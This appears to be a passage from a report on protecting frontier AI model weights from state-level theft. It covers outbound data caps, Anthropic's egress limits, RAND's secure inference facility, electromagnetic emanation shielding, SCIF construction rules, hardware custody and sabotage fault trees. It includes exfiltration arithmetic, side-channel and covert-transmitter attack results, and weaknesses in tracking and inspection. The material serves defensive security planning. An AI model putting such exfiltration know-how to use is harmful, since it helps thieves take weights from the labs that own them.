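Working backwards from how long an intruder might remain hidden is a more useful way to set the limit. For SL4, RAND suggested capping a year's output at 5 percent of the weights' size. For the half-terabyte version, that is 25 gigabytes a year, an average of 6.3 kilobits a second. At about four bytes per token, the link could carry 200 tokens a second, enough for four people each receiving 50 tokens a second. One megabit a second would serve more than 600 people at that speed, but an intruder could copy out the same model in 46 days.

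A public service cannot operate within either limit. A service producing ten million tokens a second for all its customers would send out 320 megabits of legitimate text a second, enough to carry the half-terabyte model in three and a half hours. Customers would notice if a thief replaced all the answers, but a thief who hid data in 1 percent of the traffic could get the whole model out in about two weeks.

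One defence is to check whether the answers came from the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that re-runs a sample of the requests and compares the results, since text with stolen data hidden in it would tend to differ from what the model would have written. The scheme fails if an intruder also controls the checking server, so the paper suggests keeping that server's code simple or running several servers under independent teams.

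Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on data leaving Weight Enclaves, so that it holds even if every other defence fails and nobody detects the theft. They have not set a figure, but they suggest ways to work within a low cap, such as removing a model's working notes from its answers before the answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment and having a less capable model outside carry it out. The cap must apply to all exits combined, because ten links capped at one megabit each can together carry ten megabits. IAPS notes that weights can also leave through covert channels or the management network that technicians use to control servers.

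A cap on outbound data works only because weights are much larger than anything the enclave has to send out. It does not protect research secrets, because an important training method may fit on one page. RAND has since published a separate framework for protecting such algorithmic insights, which covers 44 ways of stealing them. Model outputs are also a problem, because a rival can train its own model to imitate them. One billion tokens, or about four gigabytes, would pass through a one-megabit-per-second link in about nine hours.

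### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic is the clearest public example of a lab limiting the data that can leave the systems holding its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced these limits and called them "preliminary". Most of the company's other new security measures followed established practice, but it described this one as more experimental. Anthropic did not publish a rate, but it expected to eventually lower the limits enough that a thief who had already broken in would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed.

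Before Anthropic could limit the data leaving its systems, it had to find out what was leaving and why, which also improved its ability to detect attacks in general. The protections were not meant to stop states that specifically target the company, and Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on 19 October 2026, commits the company to protections at least as rigorous as those it had in February, but does not mention the egress limits by name. The limits are therefore presumably still in place, but outsiders cannot tell how strict they have become.

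Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a plan to simulate isolated networks at a very small scale, with "green lines" for limited remote connections and matching physical security. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to run some inference (the use of finished models) in isolated environments soon. It had given other work priority over the matching physical controls. In the same update, it added a goal on physical security because it is building more data centers of its own. Without strong physical controls, anyone who can get into the room can still reach an isolated network's drives and cables, so it seems too early to count the prototype as a defence against states.

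### RAND's secure inference data center

Anthropic is adding restrictions to systems that many people already use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) instead proposes a new building used only to run finished models at SL5. It would protect the algorithms and users' data as well as the weights, and aim to stop attackers from altering the model or its answers.

The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts, which RAND calls realms. Data diodes control the direction of traffic between them, and formally verified protocols govern what may cross. For example, a request might enter through an inward diode, pass through a component that accepts only text in a fixed format, and reach the machines that hold the weights. The answer would leave by another route with its own checks.

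Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component does what its specification requires for every possible input, whereas testing can cover only some inputs. Proofs take more work as software grows. The proof for seL4, a verified operating system core of about 10,000 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years. RAND therefore keeps features to a minimum and uses formal methods on the components that need the most assurance, in a process that runs from the overall concept down to the circuits. A proof still depends on its assumptions, so the weights can get out of a verified system if someone swaps a chip or the specification omits a way for data to leak.

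*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, applies a similar approach to individual devices. It describes purpose-built hardware for holding weights, which might be easier to verify than a standard AI chip because it would be simpler.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a presentation from March, explains the reasoning behind this kind of design. Comer works at RAND, and the design choices in the slides closely match those in the later report, although the slides do not name it. The presentation uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method in which analysts start with the losses they cannot accept, such as a stolen model, and then work out which actions by people or machines could lead to them. They turn each dangerous action into a constraint on the design. For example, if a gateway could release too much data, the design must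 make that impossible.

Comer and Young first listed the steps that a data center has to perform and drew a generic architecture. They then removed as many steps and features as possible, defined how the remaining controls must behave, and repeated the process. It helped to think of the data center as a factory, with materials going in and products coming out. They made five main choices:

| Question | Choice | What it probably means in practice |
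|---|---|---|
| When must it be available? | Intermittently, with delays allowed | Users submit work and collect the answers later |
| What software and connections? | Fixed software, no networking | No remote updates or remote administrators |
| Standard or special equipment? | Custom, built for one purpose | Fewer features for an attacker to use |
| What may enter? | Restricted physical inputs | Few deliveries, each one easier to inspect |
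| How many people on site? | As few as possible | Fewer insiders and fewer visits to the racks |

Adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside", according to a design exercise. Nobody has tested this judgement by attacking both adapted and purpose-built facilities, but it fits the bandwidth arithmetic. A facility that tolerates delay can use a slow outward link, which one serving a public chatbot cannot do.

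Keeping people out would be hard if machines needed constant repair. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a facility with 1,000 chips would have about 11 hardware faults a month. To limit visits, the operator could install spare machines, leave broken ones switched off and send in a repair team a few times a year. Keeping the software unchanged also has a drawback, because a security flaw found after the facility opens would remain until someone brought in a new version by hand.

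RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It thinks they can be built today with proven technology, which is plausible for the diodes and the partitions. But it advises beginning detailed design and prototyping, so no one yet knows how the complete system would perform or how long verification would take. Even a successful facility would protect only the copies inside it, and the developer would still have to guard the place where it trained the model.

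### Why training is harder to confine

Training does not have to send much data out of the building. If the whole cluster is on one site, researchers mainly need progress reports and test results, which could fit through a slow link. Securing what comes in is harder, because a training team constantly changes its code, data and settings, and each change could carry an attack. A finished model, by contrast, can run for months on the same software. Thiergart and colleagues require outside data to be held for screening in a physically separate staging area, but they accept that current methods cannot reliably detect poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker.

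Training also keeps producing new checkpoints to guard, while a facility that only runs models needs at most a few fixed copies. And because a broken machine can stop the training run, technicians cannot leave the machine unrepaired for a few months, as they could in RAND's facility.

Spreading the run over several sites also means sending enormous amounts of data out of each one. In the most common method, each site works on different data and the sites combine their updates at every step. For a trillion-weight model at two bytes per value, one update is two terabytes. If a step takes 20 seconds, each site has to send 800 gigabits a second, and a link that fast could carry the one-terabyte model out in ten seconds. Under a cap of one megabit a second, a single update would take 185 days. No cap can allow this kind of training and still prevent the model from being copied out quickly.

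Sending updates less often helps, but not enough. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets sites work separately for hundreds of steps and cuts communication by a factor of about 500. The link would still need an average of 1.6 gigabits a second, enough to carry the model out in under an hour and a half. The updates are also sensitive, because someone with an early checkpoint could apply them in order and end up with the finished model.

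The same difficulty has come up in work on international agreements. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute* proposes a way to monitor data centers, and a commenter on it calls training across sites "a tricky edge case" because the bandwidth is extreme and the links between buildings are hard to secure.

The SL5 Task Force has not solved this either. It offers a speculative idea in which couriers would exchange data between sites daily, moving two terabytes per site, equal to a continuous link of 185 megabits a second. Every trip would take a model's worth of data outside the facility, and training would have to work well with only one exchange a day. The Task Force is asking outsiders for better ideas. For now, a lab following the draft would have to fit each large training run into a single facility.

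## Emanations and shielding

Computers unintentionally give off signals that network caps and searches at the door do not stop. A wire radiates whenever the current in it changes, and if the current carries data, someone with a good receiver may be able to recover some of it. The Australian Signals Directorate's government security instruction *ACSI 77C* (2023) defines TEMPEST as a codeword for investigating and controlling such "compromising emanations". TEMPEST rules date from the Cold War, when governments worried mostly about cipher machines and office equipment. Model weights contain far more data than a cipher key, so it is unclear how much of this protection an AI data center needs.

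### How signals escape and what contains them

Radio is the best-known route for information to leak out of a building. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that a modified television set outside a building could display the contents of a computer screen inside. Power cables are another route, because a processor draws more current when it works harder and some of the fluctuation travels back into the building's wiring. Metal pipes and ducts can also pick up signals and carry them outside. Electronic components vibrate slightly as their load changes, which makes a faint sound. Speech also makes walls and windows vibrate enough for sensitive instruments to detect.

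The simplest protection is distance. TEMPEST planners consider the "inspectable space" around the equipment, where eavesdropping is impractical or the owner has legal authority to find and remove a listening device. In open air, a signal loses three quarters of its power each time the distance doubles. A campus with a fence 200 metres from the servers therefore gets a good deal of protection from distance alone, while a tenant in a shared building may control only a few metres.

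Installers also separate the wiring, following documents such as NSTISS's *Red/Black Installation Guidance* (1995), which the US government wrote for its own systems. Red cables and equipment carry readable information that needs protection, and black ones carry information that is encrypted or needs no protection. A signal in a red cable can create a weak copy in a black cable beside it, and the black cable may leave the building. The SL5 draft uses the same colours for its Red and Black Zones, but divides the zones by network access.

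A filter on each power cable that crosses the boundary lets the mains current through and blocks the faster fluctuations that could carry data. Optical fiber needs no such filter, because glass does not conduct electricity. Some manufacturers sell computers with especially low emissions. NATO grades these by whether a listener could be as close as about one metre, 20 metres or 100 metres. Ordinary servers only have to meet limits on radio interference, which apply whether or not the signals reveal data. The strongest measure is to enclose a single rack or a whole room in metal.

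A government specialist called the certified TEMPEST technical authority recommends measures for each SCIF. These specialists are scarce. Phil Chance, who runs the SCIF consultancy Adamo Security Group, has worked on hundreds of projects but has communicated directly with only one such specialist. Chance also finds their advice inconsistent from one project to the next.

Other governments leave a similar amount to judgement. GCSB's *Emanation Security Threat Assessments* (2025), part of New Zealand's security manual, bases countermeasures on a threat assessment. UK MOD's *Introduction of Emanation Protection* (2025) makes each defence project responsible for choosing its own countermeasures, which should be pragmatic and cost-effective.

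### What 40 and 100 decibels mean

Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB), on a logarithmic scale:

Shielding in dB = 10 × log₁₀ (signal power without the shield ÷ signal power with it)

Every 10 dB of shielding cuts the signal's power by a factor of ten. Power in open air falls with the square of the distance, so for every 20 dB, a listener must be ten times closer to receive the same signal.

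| Shielding | Signal power falls by a factor of | A signal detectable at 100 metres is now detectable at |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 10,000 | 1 metre |
| 60 dB | 1 million | 10 centimetres |
| 80 dB | 100 million | 1 centimetre |
| 100 dB | 10 billion | 1 millimetre |

The distance rule does not hold close to the equipment, so the lower rows mean only that a listener would practically have to be inside the shield.

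The 100 dB figure comes from NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification for shielded enclosures. Armag's *Certified Shielded Enclosure (CSE)*, a manufacturer's product page, dates the specification to October 1994. According to In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an engineering article, the specification sets performance levels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, reaching 100 dB at the top of that range. To meet these levels, a room needs metal on all six sides, special doors, filters on every electrical line and treatment of every pipe and vent.

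NSA 94-106 and ICD 705 have different requirements, though designers often cite them together. The current ICD 705 specification sets no decibel figure for shielding. If the TEMPEST specialist wants a radio barrier, the builder puts foil between two layers of plasterboard and folds it a few inches onto the floor and ceiling. The screws that hold the second layer go through the foil, and most pipes and cables pass through it untreated. *In Compliance* notes that the foil named in the specification cannot provide 100 dB of shielding above 1.5 GHz even under ideal conditions. A lab that copies a SCIF wall will therefore not get a shielded room unless it asks for one separately.

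Some builders also cite a figure of 40 dB. *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements*, a flyer from the American contractor DAVIS Construction, presents it as the minimum under "new ICD 705 guidelines" for frequencies from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. Whether those guidelines exist depends on what the government changed in 2025.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

American agencies had been moving towards more shielding, though not always steadily. According to Chance, the Defense Intelligence Agency ordered radio shielding in November 2022 for every existing and future SCIF, then withdrew the order four days later. In July 2023 the Navy began requiring radio shielding in new and renovated SCIFs.

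ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the text of ICD 705, let existing SCIFs continue under the rules that applied at their last accreditation. In January 2025, the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) issued a memorandum ending this exemption. Tessa Dutko, a policy officer at the center, explained the memorandum that May to NISPPAC, a federal committee where agencies and contractors discuss industrial security. She said that at least half of all SCIFs predated the current standards (NISPPAC, 2025, transcript). Agencies agreed to have upgrade plans ready by the end of 2025 and to finish the work by the end of 2028.

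Dutko also described a revision of the whole ICD 705 series that was still in draft. NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025), the official minutes, records a plan to rewrite all 14 chapters of the technical specification.

This makes two conflicting accounts fairly easy to judge. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, said that ODNI had already updated the directive and required radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors. The alert seems to combine the memorandum, which was real, with a revision that was still unfinished. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* correctly describes a memorandum requiring old rooms to meet existing rules, but credits it to the Director of National Intelligence instead of the head of NCSC.

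The drafts ran late. Officials had expected most of them by the end of 2025, but contractors were still waiting for the new version of ICS 705-1 in March 2026, according to the minutes from NISPPAC (2026). The contractors also complained that a draft tool for assessing TEMPEST risk tended to rate every scenario as high risk, which would push companies into expensive rebuilding. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, similarly argues that applying one shielding standard everywhere overprotects some sites and underprotects others.

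NCSC's memo of 4 May 2026 withdrew the requirement for contractors to prepare upgrade plans and the common 2028 timetable. Cushman & Wakefield report that individual programmes and their government sponsors increasingly set the timing of upgrades. The construction rules still apply, as do any shielding measures an agency has required for a particular room. Under the directive, a SCIF must meet current rules when an agency re-accredits it, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

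The 40 dB figure therefore has no clear legal basis. It may come from a draft or from one agency's practice, and a builder could reasonably use it for planning. But a lab should not call 40 dB "the ICD 705 requirement" or assume that a room with 40 dB of shielding would meet NSA 94-106, which allows only a millionth as much power to escape at 10 GHz.

### What an AI chip gives away

Researchers have extracted neural network weights from the signals that running chips emit, but only from small devices at very short range. In 2019 Lejla Batina and colleagues recovered the structure and weights of small networks from microcontrollers, using a probe held close to the chip. Péter Horváth and colleagues later extracted weights the same way from Nvidia's Jetson modules, small graphics processors for robots and cameras. Ashley Kurian and colleagues placed a probe over a Google Edge TPU, an AI chip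 for small devices, and recovered the settings of each layer with more than 99 percent accuracy, which gave them the network's design but not its weights.

Desktop graphics cards leak some information over longer distances. In 2022, Henrique Teles Maia and colleagues showed that a three-dollar magnetic sensor beside a card's power cable could reveal the layers of the neural network the card was running. That year, Zihao Zhan and colleagues picked up signals from graphics cards up to six metres away and through a wall. From these signals, they could tell which website a user had opened, which takes much less information than reconstructing a model.

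None of these experiments comes close to extracting a frontier model from a data center. At one millisecond each, a trillion weights would take almost 32 years to recover, and the attacks on small devices relied on many repeated measurements. A large model is also spread over many chips, each doing thousands of calculations at once. During training, the weights change at every step, so a listener can't average out the noise by measuring the same value repeatedly. Finished weights are a somewhat easier target because they don't change.

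Encryption keys are much more exposed than weights because they are so short. In 2013 Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer extracted 4,096-bit keys from laptops within an hour by recording the sound of their electronics with a microphone up to four metres away. The attack required the laptop to decrypt messages they had chosen. In 2017 the security companies Fox-IT and Riscure recovered 256-bit keys by radio with equipment costing less than €200. This took 50 seconds at 30 centimetres and, under favourable conditions, five minutes at one metre. Hardware security modules include defences against such attacks, and a thief with a key would still need the encrypted files.

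An attacker who has already planted malicious software on a computer can also use it to transmit data deliberately. In 2024 Mordechai Guri demonstrated a method that used memory activity to send about 1,000 bits a second over several metres. At that speed, sending a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second, and sending a trillion-weight model compressed to half a terabyte would take about 127 years. Running the transmitter on many machines at once would shorten the theft, but the attacker would need receivers that could separate the signals.

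Public research shows the minimum that is possible, because intelligence agencies do not publish their best methods. Chance recalls an accrediting official who praised the TEMPEST measures in a new room and then said that all of them were "known to be compromised already". The anecdote has no technical detail, but it is a reason not to treat six metres as a safe distance. The argument from the weights' size is more robust, since even a much better receiver would have to collect trillions of bits.

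It seems reasonable for a lab to shield the systems that hold its keys first, then the offices where researchers read secrets on their screens. A one-page training method is an easier target for a radio receiver than the weights are. Shielding the accelerators mainly protects against planted transmitters and unknown methods of attack. Those threats matter at SL5, but they would be a strange priority for a lab that has not yet reached SL3.

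### Racks, rooms and halls

Openings in a shield limit how much protection it provides. Suppose the walls of a hall let through one ten-billionth of the signal power, which is 100 dB of attenuation. If one badly treated pipe lets through a hundred-thousandth, the hall as a whole provides only about 50 dB. Even without that pipe, 1,000 well-treated openings, each leaking as little as the walls, would reduce the total to about 70 dB.

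Air vents use a metal honeycomb because a radio wave cannot travel far along a metal tube that is too narrow for its wavelength. To block a 10 GHz signal, a round tube has to be narrower than about 17 millimetres. A large coolant pipe is many times wider, so the builder has to join its metal wall to the shield all the way round and may have to divide the flow among narrow tubes. Liquid in a tube lowers the width limit further, although water also absorbs much of the signal at these frequencies. Fiber is the easiest to bring in because it fits through a narrow tube, but installers must remove any metal armour before it crosses the shield.

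| | Shielded rack | Shielded room | Shielded hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant | Supply and return hoses for every rack | A few pipes of moderate size | A few very large pipes |
| Power | Filters on every rack | One set of filters for several racks | Filters for a whole building's supply |
| Fiber | Every link between racks crosses a shield | Only links leaving the room | Only links leaving the hall |
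| Repairs | Opening the door breaks the shield | Technicians work inside the closed shield | Technicians work inside the closed shield |
| Hidden receiver it would not stop | One inside the rack | One inside the room | One anywhere in the hall |

Shielded racks are standard products, but their ratings differ. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 SRE (Shielded Rack Enclosure)* offers up to 100 dB of shielding at 10 GHz. The company markets its *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026) for TEMPEST use, but that rack provides at most 80 dB. A buyer who asks only for a "TEMPEST rack" could therefore get one that lets through 100 times the power that NSA 94-106 allows at 10 GHz.

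These products suit ordinary servers better than the newest AI racks. The 5260 carries up to 3,000 pounds, about the weight of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. But the enclosure is 610 millimetres wide on the outside and the NVL72 is about 600, so the rack would not fit inside. The NVL72 also uses around 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while the 5260 comes with an optional fan tray. EP&T's trade notice *Enclosure boosts defense against EMI/RFI* describes a competing rack that exceeds NSA 94-106 and can have custom sizing and cooling, so an enclosure for AI racks could probably be made to order.

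Power becomes harder to filter as the shielded area grows. A 120-kilowatt rack draws about 170 amps on each of three phases at 415 volts. A 20-megawatt hall would draw nearly 28,000 amps per phase at the same voltage, but less than 850 at 13,800 volts. The designer could filter the supply at the higher voltage and put the transformers inside the shield, but this would probably require custom filters and would bring electrical contractors into the protected area.

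Size alone does not rule out a shielded hall. The US Air Force tests aircraft in a shielded chamber in California that measures about 80 by 76 metres and can hold a bomber. Unlike a test chamber, though, the hall would have to remove 20 megawatts of heat around the clock. The military's usual guidance is also for much smaller rooms. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a Navy guide specification, covers welded rooms of less than 50 square metres.

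Shielded rooms look like the best compromise for keys, network encryption equipment and the small systems on which researchers study a finished model. The choice is harder for a large cluster. Shielding each rack multiplies the number of openings and seals, and with several hardware faults a day across the cluster, some racks will often be open. Shielding the whole hall avoids this, but a hidden device could still receive signals anywhere inside, so this option requires strict searches and a ban on phones.

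### The SL5 draft and AI705

The SL5 draft applies TEMPEST to both the building and the racks. *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* calls for radio shielding around Red Zones, dedicated power conditioning and wired connections only, all designed into the building as far as practicable. *Security Architecture*, another page of the draft, adds shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106 for Weight Enclave systems that process covered models. Taken literally, this would mean about 1,400 shielded racks for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators at 72 per rack. The Task Force would do well to accept a shielded room or hall as an alternative, since the published evidence points to keys as the easier target.

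For its TEMPEST countermeasures, the draft refers to NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, a laboratory test for equipment. The government has released only parts of that document, and In Compliance lists NSA 94-106, another standard behind these requirements, as unavailable to the public. A private lab could hire a firm that knows both documents, but the lab's customers and outside critics would have trouble checking the result.

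Red Zone walls must also meet Sound Group 3 or 4, which are SCIF ratings. At Group 3, people outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Inspectors often test this by listening while someone talks on the other side of the wall. One of the drafts that Dutko described would replace the listening test with measuring instruments, and a lab could adopt that improvement without waiting for the government.

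The Task Force has not decided how much of ICD 705 an AI site needs. The answer depends partly on whether the site must protect only weights and keys or also prevent sabotage and the theft of algorithms. The draft suggests that SL5 may call for an updated ICD 705 and supplements for AI data centers.

AI705 is the first public sign of such a supplement. Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force presented it at an online workshop on 23 July 2026. The workshop programme (NIST, 2026) describes it as an overlay on ICD 705 for secure work areas and emanation protection at frontier AI data centers. AI705 is the Task Force's proposal, not a NIST standard, although NIST's workshop announcement, *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), presents the event as part of the agency's effort to develop standards for secure AI data centers.

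The government is separately drafting ICS 705-05, a standard for data centers that handle compartmented intelligence. Cloud companies reviewed a draft in May 2025 and warned that parts of it would be very difficult to meet, according to Dutko. They asked for more freedom to agree on alternatives with accrediting officials. The standard, if NCSC publishes it, could answer many of the questions about shielding large halls that AI705 also has to address.

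Commercial standards offer little help with emanations in the meantime. ISO/IEC 27002, the guidance that accompanies ISO/IEC 27001, advises organisations to reduce leakage through electromagnetic emanations but gives no shielding level. NIST SP 800-53 has a control for such leakage, PE-19, but it is not in NIST's low, moderate or high baseline. A lab that follows FAI's advice to start from the high baseline should add PE-19, because an auditor working from that baseline would have no reason to ask about emanations.

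## Power, cooling, construction and deliveries

Even a shielded room needs builders, electricity, coolant and a steady supply of new parts. Providing these brings outsiders and their equipment past the barriers, sometimes before the alarms are working. A state may never need to break in if it can hide a device in a wall or a network card.

### Building a SCIF

In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding that the Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure, including in concrete poured off-site. American workers later rebuilt the top floors, and the building opened in 2000. The construction rules for SCIFs guard against this kind of attack.

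Every SCIF project needs a construction security plan. The site security manager writes it, and the accrediting official must approve it before anyone awards the building contract. It covers who may work on the site, how they handle the drawings, and how guards search people and vehicles. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), a manual for military projects, tells designers not to identify the SCIF on their drawings, though they can label it a "Controlled Area". A lab can likewise keep quiet about which hall will hold the weights, even though it can't hide an AI campus that uses as much power as a city.

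Inside the United States, SCIF builders must normally be American companies using citizens, permanent residents or certain protected immigrants such as refugees. The workers do not need a clearance. Abroad, uncleared workers may put up the main structure, but cleared Americans must do the finish work, which includes closing up the walls. Construction surveillance technicians, who have Top Secret clearances and training in both building trades and hidden devices, watch the uncleared workers. *ICS 705-1* requires these technicians only abroad, and only when the contractors are not cleared.

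A lab that copied the domestic rules would therefore check its builders' immigration status and might have nobody on site who could recognise a bug. That is weak protection against a state that can recruit an American electrician. The overseas division of labour seems better for Red Zones. Ordinary contractors could build the shell, and a small vetted crew could then pull the cables and close the walls while a technician watches.

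Similar rules apply to materials for SCIFs built abroad. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, cleared staff may pick SCIF materials at random from a project's general stock, up to 35 percent of it in low- and medium-threat countries and 25 percent elsewhere, so a supplier cannot know which panels will go into the secure room. Anything that staff cannot inspect must travel under constant escort or in a container that reveals tampering. If the escort loses sight of the load, nobody may use it in a SCIF. Approved materials are kept in a locked storage area under cleared guards.

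A lab that is building several halls could use the same method and pick the Weight Enclave's wall panels, pipes and cables at random from the whole campus's supplies. This would not work for custom items such as shielded doors, because the supplier knows they are for the secure area.

### Live halls beside building work

Dunton found that many data center campuses open one hall while builders are still working on the next. SCIF rules require barriers between construction workers and an operating facility, but they are written for renovations. A large AI campus may have thousands of builders on site, and the work can go on for years.

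During construction, builders have passes for the campus gate, so the live hall needs its own fence and entrance. For the same reason, a lab should not accept the longer alarm response time that security in depth would otherwise allow. Building noise also gives an intruder cover, as the hammering did at Y-12.

Shared pipes and cables are harder to separate. SCIF rules keep utilities that serve other areas out of the facility unless the accrediting official approves safeguards. On a campus built in stages, a water main for the third hall may run through the first, and the contractor who extends it would need access to a Red Zone. Designers can avoid this fairly easily if they plan all the routes before the first hall opens. Under the same rules, electricity should enter a SCIF at a single point, which conflicts with the usual data center practice of bringing in two feeds by different routes.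 The lab would do better to keep both feeds and guard both entry points, because with a single feed, one excavation accident could stop the cluster.

Existing halls are the hardest case. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can add secure construction at short notice. When an agency expands an overseas SCIF into space it has not controlled, the rules require "maximum demolition" of that space first. A lab that used unvetted workers to build its hall would have the same problem, because it could not easily check what is inside the walls.

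### Hardware that arrives and leaves

Data center hardware comes from dozens of suppliers, and ICT Today (2026), a trade magazine, describes openings for attackers at every stage from manufacture to operation. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, adding surveillance devices and sending it on. Other leading states can presumably do the same.

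The SL5 draft calls for labs to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Labs must also test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. These tests check that the host computer cannot read the chip's protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity and that it rejects unsigned firmware.

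Sampling works well against a flaw that affects a whole production run. If 5 percent of the chips have it, testing 100 will find at least one with a probability above 99 percent. It works badly against a few targeted implants. Suppose a spy has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000, and the lab tests 1,000 at random:

P(at least one altered chip in the sample) ≈ 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

To raise this to 95 percent, the lab would have to test about 26,000 chips, and the test would have to recognise an altered chip every time. A lab therefore depends more on custody, an unbroken record of who has held each part, to protect against targeted tampering. It can also assign parts to racks at random, so a spy who alters one cannot choose the machine it goes into.

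SCIF rules fit a training hall poorly because they are written for facilities where most equipment stays in place. Their maintenance section covers copiers and fax machines, and official inspections may be up to five years apart. A 100,000-chip cluster has about 37 hardware faults a day, and even if only a third of them needed a new part, staff would install more than 22,000 parts in five years. NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, builds on earlier security work on supercomputers, which resemble training clusters more than offices do because they also consist of thousands of machines that break regularly.

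A lab could do most of the inspection in advance by keeping spares in a secure store, as SCIF builders do with their materials. This is much easier than X-raying a network card while a training run is held up. At 12 replacements a day, three months' stock is about 1,100 parts. For each replacement, a technician would take a spare at random and log the serial numbers of the old and new parts.

The lab should also keep custody of failed parts and destroy failed drives on site. An unplugged accelerator no longer holds any weights, but it may still hold the secret key that proves its identity. The lab should revoke that identity before the accelerator leaves, so that nobody can use the key to make another device look trustworthy. Repaired parts are also a risk. Under SCIF rules, a portable device left unattended abroad may not come back into the facility, and a lab could reasonably apply the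 same rule to parts returning from an outside repair shop.

### What the 2026 thefts show about custody

*Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises an NBC investigation that identified about two dozen thefts of data center components in transit across the United States since 2025. In one case, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a campus in Fayetteville, Georgia. The trailer was found a few days later without its $13 million of equipment. In another, someone rammed the escort of a shipment to Texas and manipulated the GPS tracker, and a $10 million server rack disappeared. Industry figures and investigators put the losses since June 2026 at more than $100 million.

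TechSpot reports that in April thieves stole 34,560 optical transceiver cables and 96 network switch modules that were in transit from Mississippi to Texas. It also cites figures from the tracking firm CargoNet, which show that the number of thefts of all kinds of cargo fell by 26 percent in a year while the total value stolen more than doubled, so the average theft was worth at least 2.7 times as much. CargoNet told Fortune (2026) that the disruption from a theft can cost a company several times the value of the stolen equipment.

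These thieves seem to want goods they can resell. New servers contain no weights, and none of these accounts mentions tampering. The losses are also tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry spends each year. But the thieves defeated an escort and a tracker, safeguards that a lab might otherwise cite as proof that nobody had touched a shipment. A spy could open a trailer and close it again in less time than thieves need to empty it, and nobody would report a theft.

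Manufacturers are responding to cargo theft with serial numbers and more trackers, according to TechRadar's *AI data center supplies hit by cargo thieves*. These measures help recover stolen goods and make them harder to sell, but they do much less to show whether someone has altered a part. Detecting alterations requires tamper-evident seals and an inspection on arrival. For Weight Enclaves, labs should adopt the overseas SCIF rule and reject any shipment with an unexplained gap in custody. Ordinary data centers could still use recovered equipment.

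### Finding the vital areas of a training hall

To decide which parts of a plant need the strongest protection against sabotage, nuclear engineers start with an unacceptable outcome, such as a large release of radiation. They work backwards through every combination of failures that could cause it and record these in a fault tree. A plant's existing safety analysis supplies much of the tree (Sandia National Laboratories, 2008). Analysts then link each act of sabotage to the places where someone could carry it out, and invert the tree to find sets of areas where guarding every area in the set would prevent all the sabotage scenarios. A training text published through the U.S. Department of Energy suggests choosing between these sets by their effects on safety, security, operations and cost.

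The method also works for a data center. Suppose a lab cannot accept losing its training hall for more than two weeks, and the site has seven relevant areas:

| Area | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|
| Transformer yard (T) | No grid power, but the generators take over |
| Generator yard (G) | No backup power, but the grid still works |
| Switch room A | Switch room B can supply the whole hall |
| Switch room B | Switch room A can supply the whole hall |
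| Pump room (P) | No coolant reaches the racks |
| Control room (C) | An intruder can cut power and coolant or damage the pumps |
| Training hall (H) | The machines themselves are lost |

Sabotage succeeds if the attacker reaches:

(T and G) or (A and B) or P or C or H

Swapping every "and" with "or" gives the areas the lab has to protect:

(T or G) and (A or B) and P and C and H

The lab therefore needs to protect five of the seven areas as vital areas, choosing one from each of the two pairs. The generator yard looks easier to protect than the transformers, because the transformers may belong to the power company, but the lab would also need to protect the fuel deliveries. Generators for a 20-megawatt hall would burn roughly 120,000 litres of diesel a day, or about four tanker loads.

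The tree also shows where buying equipment could remove the need for a guard. If the lab kept spare pumps that technicians could install within a week, losing the pump room would no longer stop the hall for two weeks, and the room would come off the list. Building a second pump room elsewhere would not shorten the list, since the lab would still have to protect one of the two. But the lab could choose to protect the one deep inside the site and let contractors service the other more freely.

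Operators have little time to react when liquid cooling fails. If a 120-kilowatt rack holds 50 kilograms of water and the flow stops, the water warms by 30 degrees in under a minute, ignoring the heat that the metal absorbs. Chips normally shut themselves down before they burn out, so the main loss from a stopped pump is the work done since the last checkpoint. Contaminated coolant could do more lasting damage by corroding or clogging every rack on the same loop, so staff should test each delivery before adding it.

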